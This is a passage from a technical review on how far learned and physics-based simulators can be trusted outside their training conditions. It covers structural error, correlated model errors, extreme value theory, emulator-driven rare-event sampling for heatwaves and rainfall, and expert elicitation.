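Climate scientists' case for trusting physics-based models in a new climate depends on how they build and check them, not on a better fit to the present. Landsberg and colleagues found that these models had larger average errors than the AI models and varied too much compared with ERA5.

Some of the equations in climate models express conservation laws, which hold in any climate. The earlier version of ACE warmed the atmosphere without a source of energy, which a model that enforces these laws cannot do.

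Scientists can also test many processes one at a time, and a process may stay within familiar conditions even when the climate as a whole does not. Beucler and colleagues give the example of snow, whose properties depend on temperature, humidity and snowfall. Today's range of latitudes and altitudes plausibly already covers the conditions for snow in a warmer world. A high valley may one day have snow like that of a lower valley today. Testing a snow model this way is a form of translocation in which there is reason to believe that the conditions overlap.

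Finally, a physics-based model can keep causes separate. In the design Beucler and colleagues describe, greenhouse gases act on the atmosphere only through radiation, while changes in land use act through the surface. Scientists can then change one cause and follow its effects. An emulator with a six-hour step may blend these effects into a single learned update. Even so, parts of a physics-based model that each pass their own tests can interact in ways that nobody has tested.

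Developers of learned models can partly replace each of these grounds. Clark and colleagues enforce energy conservation by adding the same small temperature correction everywhere after each step. This fixes the global total, but the model can still put the heat in the wrong place. Developers can also train on simulations that surround the conditions of interest. An earlier version of ACE, trained on climates with one, two and four times the recent carbon dioxide level, accurately reproduced SHiELD's climate at three times that level. However, the emulator also reproduces SHiELD's errors.

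Changing one input at a time is the closest equivalent to testing a single process. Subel and Zanna's emulator warmed the water near 60 degrees south when they changed only the heat entering the Southern Ocean, and cooled the water further north when they changed only the east–west wind. Both effects match the physical explanation of the full change. However, Subel and Zanna could not check the size of each effect separately, because there were no CESM2 simulations with only one of these changes.

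### When the physics is partly fitted too

Critics can reply that a physics-based model also depends heavily on fitted parameters, such as those in its formulas for clouds and turbulence. Beucler and colleagues call these processes a dominant source of uncertainty in climate projections. If a fitted cloud formula largely determines how much the world warms, a model can obey conservation laws and still get the warming wrong. Physics-based models disagree considerably about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause.

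Physics-based climate models also contain parts fitted to data, but those parts have a more limited role. In a model that enforces conservation, a fitted cloud formula can move heat and water around but cannot create them. Scientists can compare the formula with satellite measurements and detailed simulations of individual clouds, and test how much the model's results depend on its parameters. CliMA, a climate model that combines physical equations with learned components, has tools for estimating which parameter values are compatible with the observations and carrying that range through to the projections, though the range does not cover structural error. In a purely learned model, nearly everything is fitted, so it is much harder to isolate the part that has to extrapolate.

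How much trust a physics-based model deserves depends on the output. Energy conservation and the record of past projections support its projections of global average warming. Its projections of changes in local storms rely more on fitted formulas and have a much more limited record. A learned component can be the safer part of a model. For example, in a model that conserves water and energy, a network that predicts snow may be operating within the conditions it was fitted to while a hand-written cloud formula is operating outside the conditions it was fitted to.

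## Why agreement among models is weak evidence

When nobody can observe the conditions of interest, scientists often run several models and check whether they agree. Agreement would be strong evidence if the models' errors were independent, because many independent errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. But models that share equations, code or training data can also share errors, and so may agree on a wrong answer.

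### Structural error inside and outside the data

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced the usual way of writing structural error:

observation(x) = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions, such as rainfall, and θ for the model's parameters. The noise is measurement error. The discrepancy δ(x) is the structural error, the part of the mismatch that remains even with the best parameters.

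O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrates it with a machine that turns effort x into work. The model is a straight line, work = θx, and the true θ is 0.65. Friction makes the real machine less efficient at high effort, so it produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan fitted the straight line to noisy observations and ignored the discrepancy:

| Observations | Estimate of θ from efforts of 0.1 to 4 | Estimate of θ from efforts of 2 to 6 |
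|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More data reduced the uncertainty of the estimates without bringing them closer to the true value. With 91 observations at the higher efforts, the true value was 17 standard deviations from the estimate.

Learning the discrepancy, δ, from the data and adding it to the model's predictions does not reliably correct them far outside the fitting conditions. With θ at 0.565, the discrepancy stays between about +0.06 and −0.09 for efforts up to 4. At an effort of 20, the line predicts 11.3 and the machine produces 6.5, so the discrepancy is −4.8. Many smooth curves would fit the small errors below 4, and most would be badly wrong at 20. Kennedy and O'Hagan represent δ with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve that returns to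 its average, usually zero, away from the data. Far from the fitting conditions, the prediction therefore returns to that of the uncorrected model.

The data also cannot separate the parameters θ from the discrepancy term δ, because for any θ there is a δ that makes the fit perfect. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that fitting without δ distorts the parameters to compensate for the model's faults, while a δ that is too flexible absorbs the variation that should have determined the parameters.

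Extrapolation therefore needs knowledge about δ that does not come from the fitted data. For the machine, O'Hagan assumes that friction causes no loss at zero effort and more loss as effort rises. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, fix the average discrepancy over chosen parts of the range. They report accurate predictions for mirrors used in chip-making at temperatures far above those in their training data. When they have no better information, they set the average to zero, and a wrong choice would distort the extrapolation.

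Neural networks have structural errors too. The river-flow LSTM cannot predict more than 73 millimetres per day, so its discrepancy δ can be near zero on ordinary days but is at least 110 for a flood of 183. Experts will usually find it harder to make assumptions about δ for a network than for the machine, because a network's weights do not correspond to physical quantities such as friction.

### What the spread of climate models measures

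An IPCC explainer reproduced by MetLink (2020) notes that some climate models do better on certain variables but none is clearly best overall, which is partly why scientists run many of them. Modelling centres choose different formulas for clouds and other processes, so the spread of their results gives some idea of how much those choices matter.

This spread would be a probability distribution only if the models were a random sample of all the ways the climate might work, but the sample is whatever models the centres have built. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by their simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall. Models from the same institution produced similar patterns, as did models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. A follow-up by Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that the next generation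 matched observations better, but that most of its models were still strongly tied to their predecessors. Some also shared ideas and code with other models. If one centre submits three versions of a model and another submits one, weighting every version equally gives the first centre three times the weight of the second.

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose N models have errors with the same variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of the models' average then has variance

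(1/N²) · (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) = σ² · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For M independent models, the variance would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Twenty models with an error correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent models (20/10.5). Adding more models hardly helps, because with this correlation the effective number can never exceed 2.

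The spread among the models also leaves out the error they share, because its expected variance is only σ²(1 − ρ). If each of the 20 models typically errs by 1 degree, their results will have a standard deviation of about 0.71 degrees. Someone who treats the models as independent will divide this by the square root of 20 and conclude that the average has a standard error of 0.16 degrees, when it is actually 0.72 degrees.

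The formula assumes that all models are equally good and equally related, which is never quite true. Its ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, not their outputs. Two models may agree harmlessly because both contain the correct law of energy conservation. Scientists need the true answer to measure ρ, so for an unobserved climate they can only estimate it from errors in observed conditions.

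### How the IPCC adjusts for shared errors

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report (2013) allowed for errors shared among climate models by placing less confidence in their range of projections. For its highest emissions scenario, it projected that 2081–2100 would be 2.6 to 4.8 degrees Celsius warmer than 1986–2005. This was the 5 to 95 per cent range of the models' results, which would have a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth if the models were a random sample of the possibilities. The IPCC called the range only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66 per cent, so the chance of an outcome outside it could be as high as one in three instead of one in ten. The IPCC based this adjustment on a judgement about how much the models might have missed, not on a formula.

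By the time of the Sixth Assessment Report (2021), several new models projected more warming than other evidence supported. The new models' estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees. The IPCC used evidence from observed warming, ancient climates and individual processes to set a best estimate of 3 degrees and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5. For its temperature projections, it combined model results constrained by past warming with a simple climate model adjusted to that assessment, rather than starting from the models' raw range as it had before.

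Engineers could likewise give less weight to driving simulators that overestimate tyre grip in recorded skids. This helps only if a simulator's errors on recorded skids are related to its errors on the hazard of interest. For global temperature, there are physical reasons to expect such a link, because a model that responds too strongly to greenhouse gases will usually exaggerate both past and future warming.

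### Models that fit equally well

Hydrologists have a related problem even with a single model, because many parameter sets can fit a river's record about equally well. The hydrologist Keith Beven popularised the term equifinality for this. Suppose the soil holds 100 millimetres of water in one version of a model and 200 in another. If the soil starts dry and no recorded storm brings more than 80 millimetres, the two versions can predict the same flows. In a storm of 150 millimetres, the first version predicts that 50 will run straight into the river, while the second predicts none.

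Beven's response was to use every acceptable model instead of looking for a single best one. The hydrologist decides beforehand how large an error is acceptable, based on how accurate the measurements are. If a river gauge can be wrong by 20 per cent, for example, a model might have to stay within 20 per cent of the recorded flow. The hydrologist then tries many parameter sets and model structures, and predicts with all those that stay within the limits. In the soil example, both versions are kept, and the prediction for the large storm is a range from 0 to 50 millimetres of immediate runoff.

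This procedure can reject every model, whereas a method that only ranks models would still select one as the best. Choi and Beven (2007) tested a rainfall–runoff model on 15 types of hydrological conditions. Many parameter sets looked good over the whole year, but none was acceptable for every type of condition on every measure.

The range of predictions from the surviving models depends on which models the hydrologist tried and how strict the limits were, so it is not a probability distribution. If every model lacks a fast route for surface runoff, they may all underestimate a flood. The limits do stop people from keeping a bad model merely because it agrees with the others. Three of the AI climate models simulated cooler land when the sea warmed by 4 degrees, and a limit requiring land to warm would have ruled out all three, however closely they agreed.

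### Whether small structural errors ruin probabilities

Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and colleagues argued in 2014 that even a very small structural error can make a model's probability forecasts worthless. Erica Thompson named this the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting state grows until the forecast is useless. Forecasters can allow for the butterfly effect by running a model from many slightly different starting states, but all those runs contain the same structural error.

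Frigg and colleagues used an imaginary fish population, and a similar calculation shows the problem. Let x be the population as a share of its maximum, and let q = x(1 − x). Suppose that

model: next x = 4q

reality: next x = 3.92q + 0.32q²

After one step from the same state, the model and reality never differ by more than 0.005. Starting from 0.2, however, the model gives 0.40 after eight steps, while the real value is 0.93. If the forecaster runs the model from many starting points between 0.1999 and 0.2001, its results fall between about 0.37 and 0.43, while the real values fall between about 0.91 and 0.95. The runs agree closely, but the forecast assigns no probability to the real outcome.

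The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that a striking example does not show that climate models behave the same way. They also argued that climate projections concern long-run statistics, not the state on a particular date, so errors in individual trajectories may not matter much. Frigg and Smith answered in 2022 that their claim applied only to structurally unstable models, meaning those in which a small change to the equations can greatly change the behaviour. Much of the dispute is therefore about how common such models are, which the fish example cannot settle.

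How much a small error matters depends on the danger being simulated. If a car brakes in a straight line, an error of 1 per cent in friction changes the stopping distance by about 1 per cent. In a pile-up, the same error could decide whether a car misses the one in front or hits it and spins into another lane. Winsberg and Goodwin's point about long-run statistics gives little reassurance here, because the engineer wants to know what follows from one particular starting state. Engineers can change the simulator slightly, for example by using versions saved at different stages of training, and see how much the outcome changes. If it changes a lot, they should not rely on probabilities from a single version. A stable outcome is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because all the versions may share a larger error.

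### Copies, designs and different kinds of simulator

Agreement among learned simulators means different things depending on what the developers varied:

| What differs | What disagreement can reveal | What the simulators still share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state or random seed | Sensitivity to the start and to chance | The trained network |
| Random weights before training | Answers that the data leave open for one design | The design and the data |
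| Network design | Errors peculiar to one design | Gaps and errors in the data |
| Learned or physics-based | Errors from the data or from the equations | Any data or assumptions used in both |

Varying only the starting state can leave most of the structural error hidden. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) used four methods to make 50 slightly different starting states for each of three weather emulators. The choice of method explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in overall forecast scores, while the choice of emulator explained most of it. During the 2022 floods in Pakistan, GraphCast was good at distinguishing days of extreme rain from other days at short lead times, but SFNO was poor at it with every method.

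A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several copies of the same network and compare their predictions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, treats strong disagreement among the copies as a sign that a model is extrapolating, partly because single networks tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. But a model may still be extrapolating when the copies mostly agree. The five copies of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones all made Hurricane Lee far too weak, because varying the random initial weights could not make up for the storms missing from the training data.

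Models with different designs have more ways to disagree, but if they are trained on the same data, they can share its errors. Beucler and colleagues point out that physics-based models help produce the training data, starting states and benchmarks of most weather emulators, so faults in those models can affect all three. Landsberg and colleagues also found that the variance in monthly land temperature between five physics-based climate models was 2.18 square degrees, three times the variance between the AI models. They think the main reason is that the AI models all learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5. The hottest 1 per cent of months were also more than a degree cooler in the AI models.

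The AI models' agreement partly reflects accuracy, since they were closer to ERA5 on average than the physics-based models. But with the sea 2 degrees warmer, several of them responded in physically wrong ways, and the AI models as a group still disagreed less than the physics-based models do in the familiar climate. A user who treated the physics-based models' usual disagreement as the threshold for concern would have had no warning.

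More training data may not fix an ensemble's probabilities. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) reports that AI ensembles' distributions remained wrong as the training data grew to the equivalent of twice the ERA5 record, and attributes the error to the structure of the models' output.

Comparing a learned simulator with a physics-based one is often more informative than comparing it with retrained copies, because the two kinds tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors of ten retrained copies have a correlation of 0.95, while those of a learned and a physics-based simulator have a correlation of 0.2. If all the simulators are equally accurate, the ten copies count as 1.05 independent models and the mixed pair as 1.67. With correlations like these, a developer with a fixed budget may learn more from a second kind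 of simulator than from nine more copies. The advantage shrinks if the learned simulator was trained on the physics-based one's output, because it will inherit many of the same errors.

### Video models that report their own uncertainty

Training several copies of a large video model is usually too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate uncertainty from a single model. *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) measures how much one model's videos differ. A language model rewrites a prompt in ten more specific ways, and the video model makes ten videos for each. The method treats differences between the rewritten prompts as a sign that the request was vague, and differences between videos of the same rewritten prompt as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. On two collections of ordinary videos, higher total uncertainty went with lower accuracy,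 though on one of them the link was not significant at the 95 per cent level.

The paper's opening example shows a possible weakness in judging a model's uncertainty by how much its videos differ. A model asked for a video of "Jeff Einstein" showed Albert Einstein. If it did so every time, its videos would agree on the wrong person and the method would report little uncertainty. The method can also mistake real chance for ignorance, since a pedestrian at a kerb may step out or wait, and a good model should produce videos of both.

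Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, instead train an extra network to estimate the probability that the error in each small patch of a video is below a chosen limit. They train it with proper scoring rules such as the Brier score. On recordings of a robot arm, lower confidence went with larger errors, but the correlations were modest (−0.37 for one version and −0.17 for another).

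They also recorded 50 robot runs with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or coverings on the gripper. In the examples they show, uncertainty rises in the parts of the picture that go wrong, such as where the arm approaches a skeleton in the background. This is encouraging, but most of these changes affect how the scene looks, and a dangerous change may be barely visible. Black ice can look like a wet road, so a model that has only seen wet roads may be confident about a skid it has no basis for predicting. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee covers only conditions like those in the training data.

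Driving models are overconfident even in ordinary traffic. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 video world models up to two seconds of recorded driving from each of 200 scenes and had each model generate 16 possible futures per scene. They then compared quantities such as the distance to the car in front with what really happened. If the generated futures followed the real odds, the true value would be equally likely to take any of the 17 places in the ranking, so it would fall outside the range of the 16 generated values in 2 cases out of 17, or 11.8 per cent. It fell outside that range in 28 per cent of cases for the best model and 61 per cent for the worst. In one scene, which the researchers chose to show the failure, the car in front braked in reality but in none of the 16 futures.

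Five of the models also had significant biases in the distance to the car in front, with two placing it too far ahead and three too close. Combining models with opposite biases might therefore cover the true outcome more often than generating extra futures from one model. Neither a model's size nor whether it was built specifically for driving predicted how well it did.

Combining models cannot help with an outcome that all their training data lack. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that standard driving datasets consist almost entirely of encounters that ended safely. When the researchers gave two leading models footage from just before real accidents, the models failed systematically. Several models trained on such data could all predict a narrow escape, and their agreement would reflect which drives ended up in the datasets. *Rethinking World Models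 for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) notes that a model may not represent the relevant outcome at all, in which case generating more samples will not produce it.

None of these studies shows that reported uncertainty rises for a hazard that developers have removed from the training data. A withheld-hazard test on icy roads could check this. Developers would set an alarm level for both the model trained without ice and its control, so that each model's uncertainty exceeds its level on only 5 per cent of dry-road clips. They would then count the alarms on icy clips. If the model trained without ice predicted stopping distances badly on the icy clips but raised the alarm on only about 5 per cent of them, its uncertainty estimate would be useless as a warning of ice. A high alarm rate would be useful evidence that the alarm works for ice, but developers would need to repeat the test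 with other hazards before relying on it for one they had not thought of.

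## Estimating how often an unseen danger would occur

Even a reliable alarm would show only that a simulator is outside familiar conditions, not how often those conditions arise, which some users need to know. UK water companies, for example, have to check their supplies against a 1-in-500-year drought, and some forms of disaster financing need probabilities (Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025, *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather*).

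### Why a frequency is harder than a scenario

Frequency use needs severe events in the right proportion, which a set of scenarios need not have.

Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *Extremes on Rewind*, generated 1,000 weather histories, each 66 hours long, that all end in the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. Emergency planners could use such histories to study how a heatwave might build up. But the researchers fixed the final frame of every history, so the collection contains no information about how often such a heatwave occurs. The histories are also less useful for studying that build-up because all 1,000 start warmer than the real one and stay warm, whereas the real heat built up quickly.

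Estimating frequency also takes far more simulation. If an event has a probability p each year and researchers count how often it occurs in N independent simulated years, the typical relative error of their estimate is about 1/√(Np). Even with a perfect simulator, the error for a 1-in-1,000-year event is about 100 per cent with 1,000 simulated years, 32 per cent with 10,000 and 10 per cent with 100,000.

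### Extending a short record

Extreme value theory is the standard way to estimate events rarer than any on record. It rests on a mathematical result about the largest of many independent values, such as the wettest day of the year. As the number of values grows, the distribution of the largest can settle into only one family of shapes, the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(M ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

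Here M is the yearly maximum, μ sets the typical level and σ sets the spread. The shape parameter ξ controls the rarest events. If ξ is negative, events have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, there is no limit, but events quickly become rarer as they get larger. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and very large events are much less rare than when ξ is zero.

The T-year return level is the value that the yearly maximum has a 1 in T chance of exceeding:

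x(T) = μ + (σ/ξ) · ([−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1)

Suppose the wettest day of the year at some town has μ = 50 millimetres and σ = 15:

| Shape ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 80 | 105 | 125 |
| 0 | 84 | 119 | 154 |
| 0.1 | 88 | 138 | 199 |
| 0.2 | 93 | 163 | 274 |

(Illustrative values in millimetres.)

The four shapes give 10-year levels that differ by only 13 millimetres, so a few decades of measurements can hardly tell them apart, but their 1,000-year levels differ by a factor of more than two. With a shape of −0.1, no day could bring more than 200 millimetres, but with a shape of 0.1, a day exceeds that in about one year in a thousand. Kelder and colleagues warn that short records can lead to systematic underestimates and make unprecedented weather look impossible.

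A common alternative uses every value above a high threshold u instead of one value per year. The amounts by which those values exceed u follow the generalised Pareto distribution, which has the same shape parameter:

P(X > x | X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ′]^(−1/ξ)

Both formulas are exact only in the limit of very long blocks or very high thresholds. They also assume that the rarest events come from the same process as the less rare events used to fit them.

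### Counting events in simulated seasons

In January 2014, south-east England had 30 per cent more rain than in any previous January for over a century. Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017) asked in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* whether anyone could have anticipated it. Their method, UNSEEN (Unprecedented Simulated Extremes using Ensembles), replaces the short rainfall record with many simulations from a physics-based model.

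The UK Met Office started forecasts from observed conditions every May and November over 35 years, running 40 slightly different versions each time. Weather is chaotic, so the versions soon diverged into different winters, each of which could have happened. The forecasts gave 22,400 simulated winter months, compared with 210 observed ones.

Before counting extremes, they checked the model against observations. They drew thousands of artificial records from the simulations, each as long as the real one, and calculated the mean, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of each. A region passed if all four observed values fell within the middle 95 per cent of the artificial ones. Four of the six regions passed. The two that failed were in the wetter west, perhaps because the model represents the effect of hills on rain poorly.

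Thompson and colleagues then counted the simulated months that were wetter than the observed record. In any given winter, south-east England had a 7 per cent chance of a new monthly rainfall record, and there was a 34 per cent chance of a new record in at least one of the four regions. Several simulated Januaries were wetter than that of 2014. The Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall* reports that the government used the method in its National Flood Resilience Review.

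The large sample also shows how unreliable short records are. When Thompson and colleagues cut the simulations down to 35-year samples and fitted extreme value distributions, the upper end of the range put the yearly chance of a month with at least 234 millimetres of rain at 1 per cent. In the full set, the chance was about 0.05 per cent.

### What the check cannot see

The check compares the simulations with only 35 years of observations, and about 97 per cent of 35-year records contain no 1-in-1,000-year event. A model that could never produce such an event would therefore give almost the same four statistics as one that produced it at the right rate. Passing the check shows that the model gets ordinary and moderately rare months about right. Confidence in how often it produces rarer months has to come from its physics. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that using a single model may make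 their results overconfident.

An emulator can pass a stricter check and still get the most extreme events wrong. Wu, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation*, trained an emulator on about a century of output from a physics-based climate model and compared it with 400 other years from the same model. Daily rainfall matched to within a few per cent up to the 99.99th percentile, which an average place exceeds about once in 27 years. But over the tropical ocean, the emulator's rainfall peaked near 230 millimetres a day, while the physics-based model's exceeded 300. Over the United States, the emulator matched even the rarest events, so accurate extremes in one region are weak evidence of accurate extremes in another.

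The four statistics also don't measure the order of events, because shuffling the years would not change them. That order matters to a water company worried about three dry winters in a row. Wu and colleagues found that two versions of a simpler emulator reproduced average temperature and rainfall about equally well, but in one of them El Niño recurred far too regularly. The UNSEEN simulations also could not have tested for droughts lasting several years, because they ran for 16 months at most.

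Passing an UNSEEN-style check means even less for a learned simulator that was trained on the observations used in the check. It may match their mean and spread simply because training fitted it to them.

### Ten thousand years from an emulator

Emulators need so little computing power that they can simulate thousands of years. In the United States, engineers design dams and nuclear plants for the "probable maximum precipitation", traditionally defined as the most rain that could possibly fall. In 2024, the National Academies proposed redefining it as an amount with an extremely low yearly probability and estimating it from very large sets of climate simulations.

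Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, estimated how rare such extremes are with ACE2, an emulator trained on ERA5. They generated 10,560 years of weather in 12 runs, each of which took about 36 hours on a single graphics processor. In many places, the largest simulated values exceeded anything in ERA5. With so many years, they could estimate the 1,000-year and 10,000-year levels directly by counting, and use those estimates to test extreme value theory.

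For rainfall, the usual method of fitting yearly maxima gave levels far too high, especially in the wettest places. A single year may contain too few severe storms for the theory to apply to its maximum. Fitting only the 499 wettest days in all 10,560 years gave levels close to those found by counting. For temperature, both methods worked.

The threshold method's standard error was generally below 15 per cent of the estimate, even for most 1-in-100,000-year levels. It covers only the statistical uncertainty about ACE2's own climate. Paciorek and Cooley stress that the emulator must be close enough to real weather for the estimates to be useful, and that this is difficult or impossible to check for the most extreme events. If ACE2's tail is wrong, simulating more years will only make the wrong estimate more precise, as more data did for O'Hagan's straight line.

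The shape parameter for rainfall was negative in 56 per cent of places, which may be a sign of such a fault. A negative value implies an upper limit on rainfall, whereas earlier studies mostly found positive values. Those studies had short records and had to use lower thresholds, which may have biased their estimates upwards. In the emulator's output, too, the shape parameter fell as the threshold rose. But Paciorek and Cooley also consider it possible that ACE2's tail is lighter than the real one. In the example of the town, changing the shape parameter from 0.1 to −0.1 lowers the 1,000-year level from 199 millimetres to 125, so a dam designer needs to know which explanation is right.

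ACE2 also works with grid cells about 100 kilometres wide, which average out local downpours. Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator*, add a diffusion model that fills in detail down to 3 kilometres. Over ten years, the emulator's rain and wind closely matched those of a physics-based model up to the 99.9999th percentile, with less than a three-hundredth of the computation. But that percentile pools values from across the globe, so the stormiest places may supply most of the extremes. The match therefore doesn't show that the emulator gets the 1,000-year storm right for a particular town, and the physics-based model is itself a simulator.

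### Searching with an emulator, simulating with physics

Most simulated years in a huge ensemble contain no extreme event. Lin and colleagues note that one set of emulator forecasts for the summer of 2023, with 7,424 versions for each of 92 starting days, takes up about two petabytes. Rare-event sampling avoids much of this waste by concentrating computation on simulations that are heading towards an extreme.

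Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, combined it with an emulator in a method called AI+RES. They wanted the probability of an extremely hot first week of August in France and in the US Midwest. The method works as follows:

1. A physics-based climate model, PlaSim, starts 400 simulations on 2 July from almost identical states and runs them until they have drifted apart.
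2. Ten days before the target week, PlaSim pauses. From each simulation's current state, an emulator makes 100 quick forecasts, and their average temperature for the target week becomes that simulation's score.
3. The algorithm copies simulations with high scores and drops some with low scores, keeping the total at 400. It also records a weight for each one.
4. PlaSim slightly disturbs the copies so that they diverge, then continues all 400 simulations. The scoring and copying happen again five days before the target week and at its start.
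5. At the end, the researchers add up the weights of the simulations that became heatwaves.

The weights keep the probability correct even though the algorithm favours hot simulations. For the first selection, each simulation gets a number

s = exp(C · (score − average score) / standard deviation of scores)

where C sets how strict the selection is. The expected number of copies is s divided by the average s, and each copy then counts as the average s divided by its own s. Suppose four simulations have s values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, with an average of 2. The first gets two copies, each counting as half a simulation. The second gets one copy, which counts as one. The other two each have a 50 per cent chance of survival, and a survivor counts as two. On average, each original simulation still counts once. If one of the first simulation's copies becomes a heatwave and nothing else does, the estimated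 probability is 0.5/4, or 12.5 per cent.

The emulator therefore affects which simulations continue, but PlaSim produces every heatwave. In one run, the algorithm made many copies of a simulation that was cool on 27 July because the emulator forecast that it would soon heat up, and it did.

### How well the search worked

PlaSim is simple enough to run 50,000 times, so Lancelin and colleagues could check the results against a direct count:

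| Method | Simulations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PlaSim alone | 400 | Accurate only up to about the 50-year heatwave |
| Older rare-event sampling | 400 | Levelled off beyond about 100 years, as if heat had an upper limit |
| Emulator alone | 50,000 | Wrong even for heatwaves expected every decade or so |
| AI+RES | 400 | Accurate up to about 50,000 years |

(Results from Lancelin and colleagues.)

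The emulator, trained on 100 years of PlaSim output, was poor at estimating frequencies but good enough at ranking simulations. For the 10,000-year heatwave, direct simulation would need more than 100 times as many runs as AI+RES to produce the same number of examples. AI+RES also made the probability estimate more than 100 times as efficient for the Midwest, but for France the gain peaked at 25 times and fell to about 10 times for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues suggest that the emulator forecasts less accurately for France because it receives no information about soil moisture.

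These figures exclude the time the emulator takes to make its forecasts. The emulator forecasts about 3,600 days for each 37-day simulation, and it was only about ten times as fast as PlaSim on the hardware used, so the forecasts probably took longer than the physics in this experiment. The method should save time with detailed climate models, which can be thousands of times slower than an emulator.

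Finkel and O'Gorman (2025), in *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, achieved speed-ups of about 5 to 10 times for extremes of daily rain and temperature without using an emulator. For example, they estimated a 150-year event from 20 years of simulation. They used a different climate model, so the difference between the two results does not measure what the emulator adds.

The probabilities from AI+RES also depend on the starting state. All the simulations for a region began from the same 2 July state, and for France the researchers chose the one that had led to the hottest target week in the emulator's training data. A "1,000-year" heatwave therefore means one that follows that starting state one time in a thousand. Starting in spring would remove most of this dependence.

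In theory, the estimate is correct on average however bad the scores are, but bad scores can still cause a search to miss a danger. The older method scored simulations by their current temperature, so it tended to drop those that would heat up late. A few would occasionally survive and be weighted heavily, which keeps the average correct, but most runs of the algorithm would contain none and give too low a probability. If an emulator consistently misses one way a disaster can develop, AI+RES may miss it too. Engineers can check for this by repeating the search with a different score and letting some simulations continue at random.

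### When the learned model also depicts the event

AI+RES is designed to use the learned model to search for dangerous events and a better-founded model to depict them. Errors in the search mostly waste computing time rather than change the answer, as errors in the depiction would.

*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) uses one learned model for both jobs. The method pushes a diffusion-based climate emulator towards hot and dry weather in the Pacific Northwest and corrects the probability with weights, much as AI+RES does. For events with probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, it was 9 to 1,413 times as efficient as drawing samples at random. But it estimates how often the emulator would produce the event, which equals the frequency in the data only if the network has learned the data's distribution exactly.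 If a generator made storms too wet, as StormGen does, the method would give a precise estimate of the wrong probability. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) uses a related approach to calculate how much guidance increases the probability of a tropical cyclone in another emulator, and describes its results as early.

A second model can also give the wrong answer. Lancelin and colleagues did not test whether PlaSim's heatwaves are as frequent as real ones. But scientists can examine PlaSim's equations separately from the emulator and can replace PlaSim with a better model without changing the method.

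For some dangers, no model is better founded than the learned simulator. A learned simulator could search for situations in which a car might skid into a barrier, and a physics-based model of tyres and brakes could then simulate the skid. But no equally well-founded equations describe what a driver who panics and swerves will do. The learned simulator has to depict the swerve, and no weighting can correct its error about how often drivers swerve. Engineers can still use the swerve as a scenario, but they need to get its frequency from another source, such as traffic records or expert judgement.

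## Using expert judgement where data and models run out

If no traffic records show how often drivers swerve when debris lands in front of them, an engineer can estimate the number through structured expert elicitation. This is more careful than asking a colleague for a guess, which the engineer would have no way of checking. The organisers ask several experts for ranges instead of single numbers, and in one well-known version they also test how well each expert judges uncertainty.

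### How an elicitation works

The organisers first choose the experts. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues ran a 2018 elicitation about ice sheets, described in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They looked for active researchers of different ages, genders and specialisms, and tried not to invite several people from the same group. In their experience, a panel needs about six experts and gains little from having more than 20.

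The organisers then define the quantities. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recommend describing each one as a measurement that is possible in principle, even if not in practice. "Of 1,000 drivers who see a plank land 40 metres ahead, how many would leave their lane?" meets this requirement, but "How dangerous is debris?" does not.

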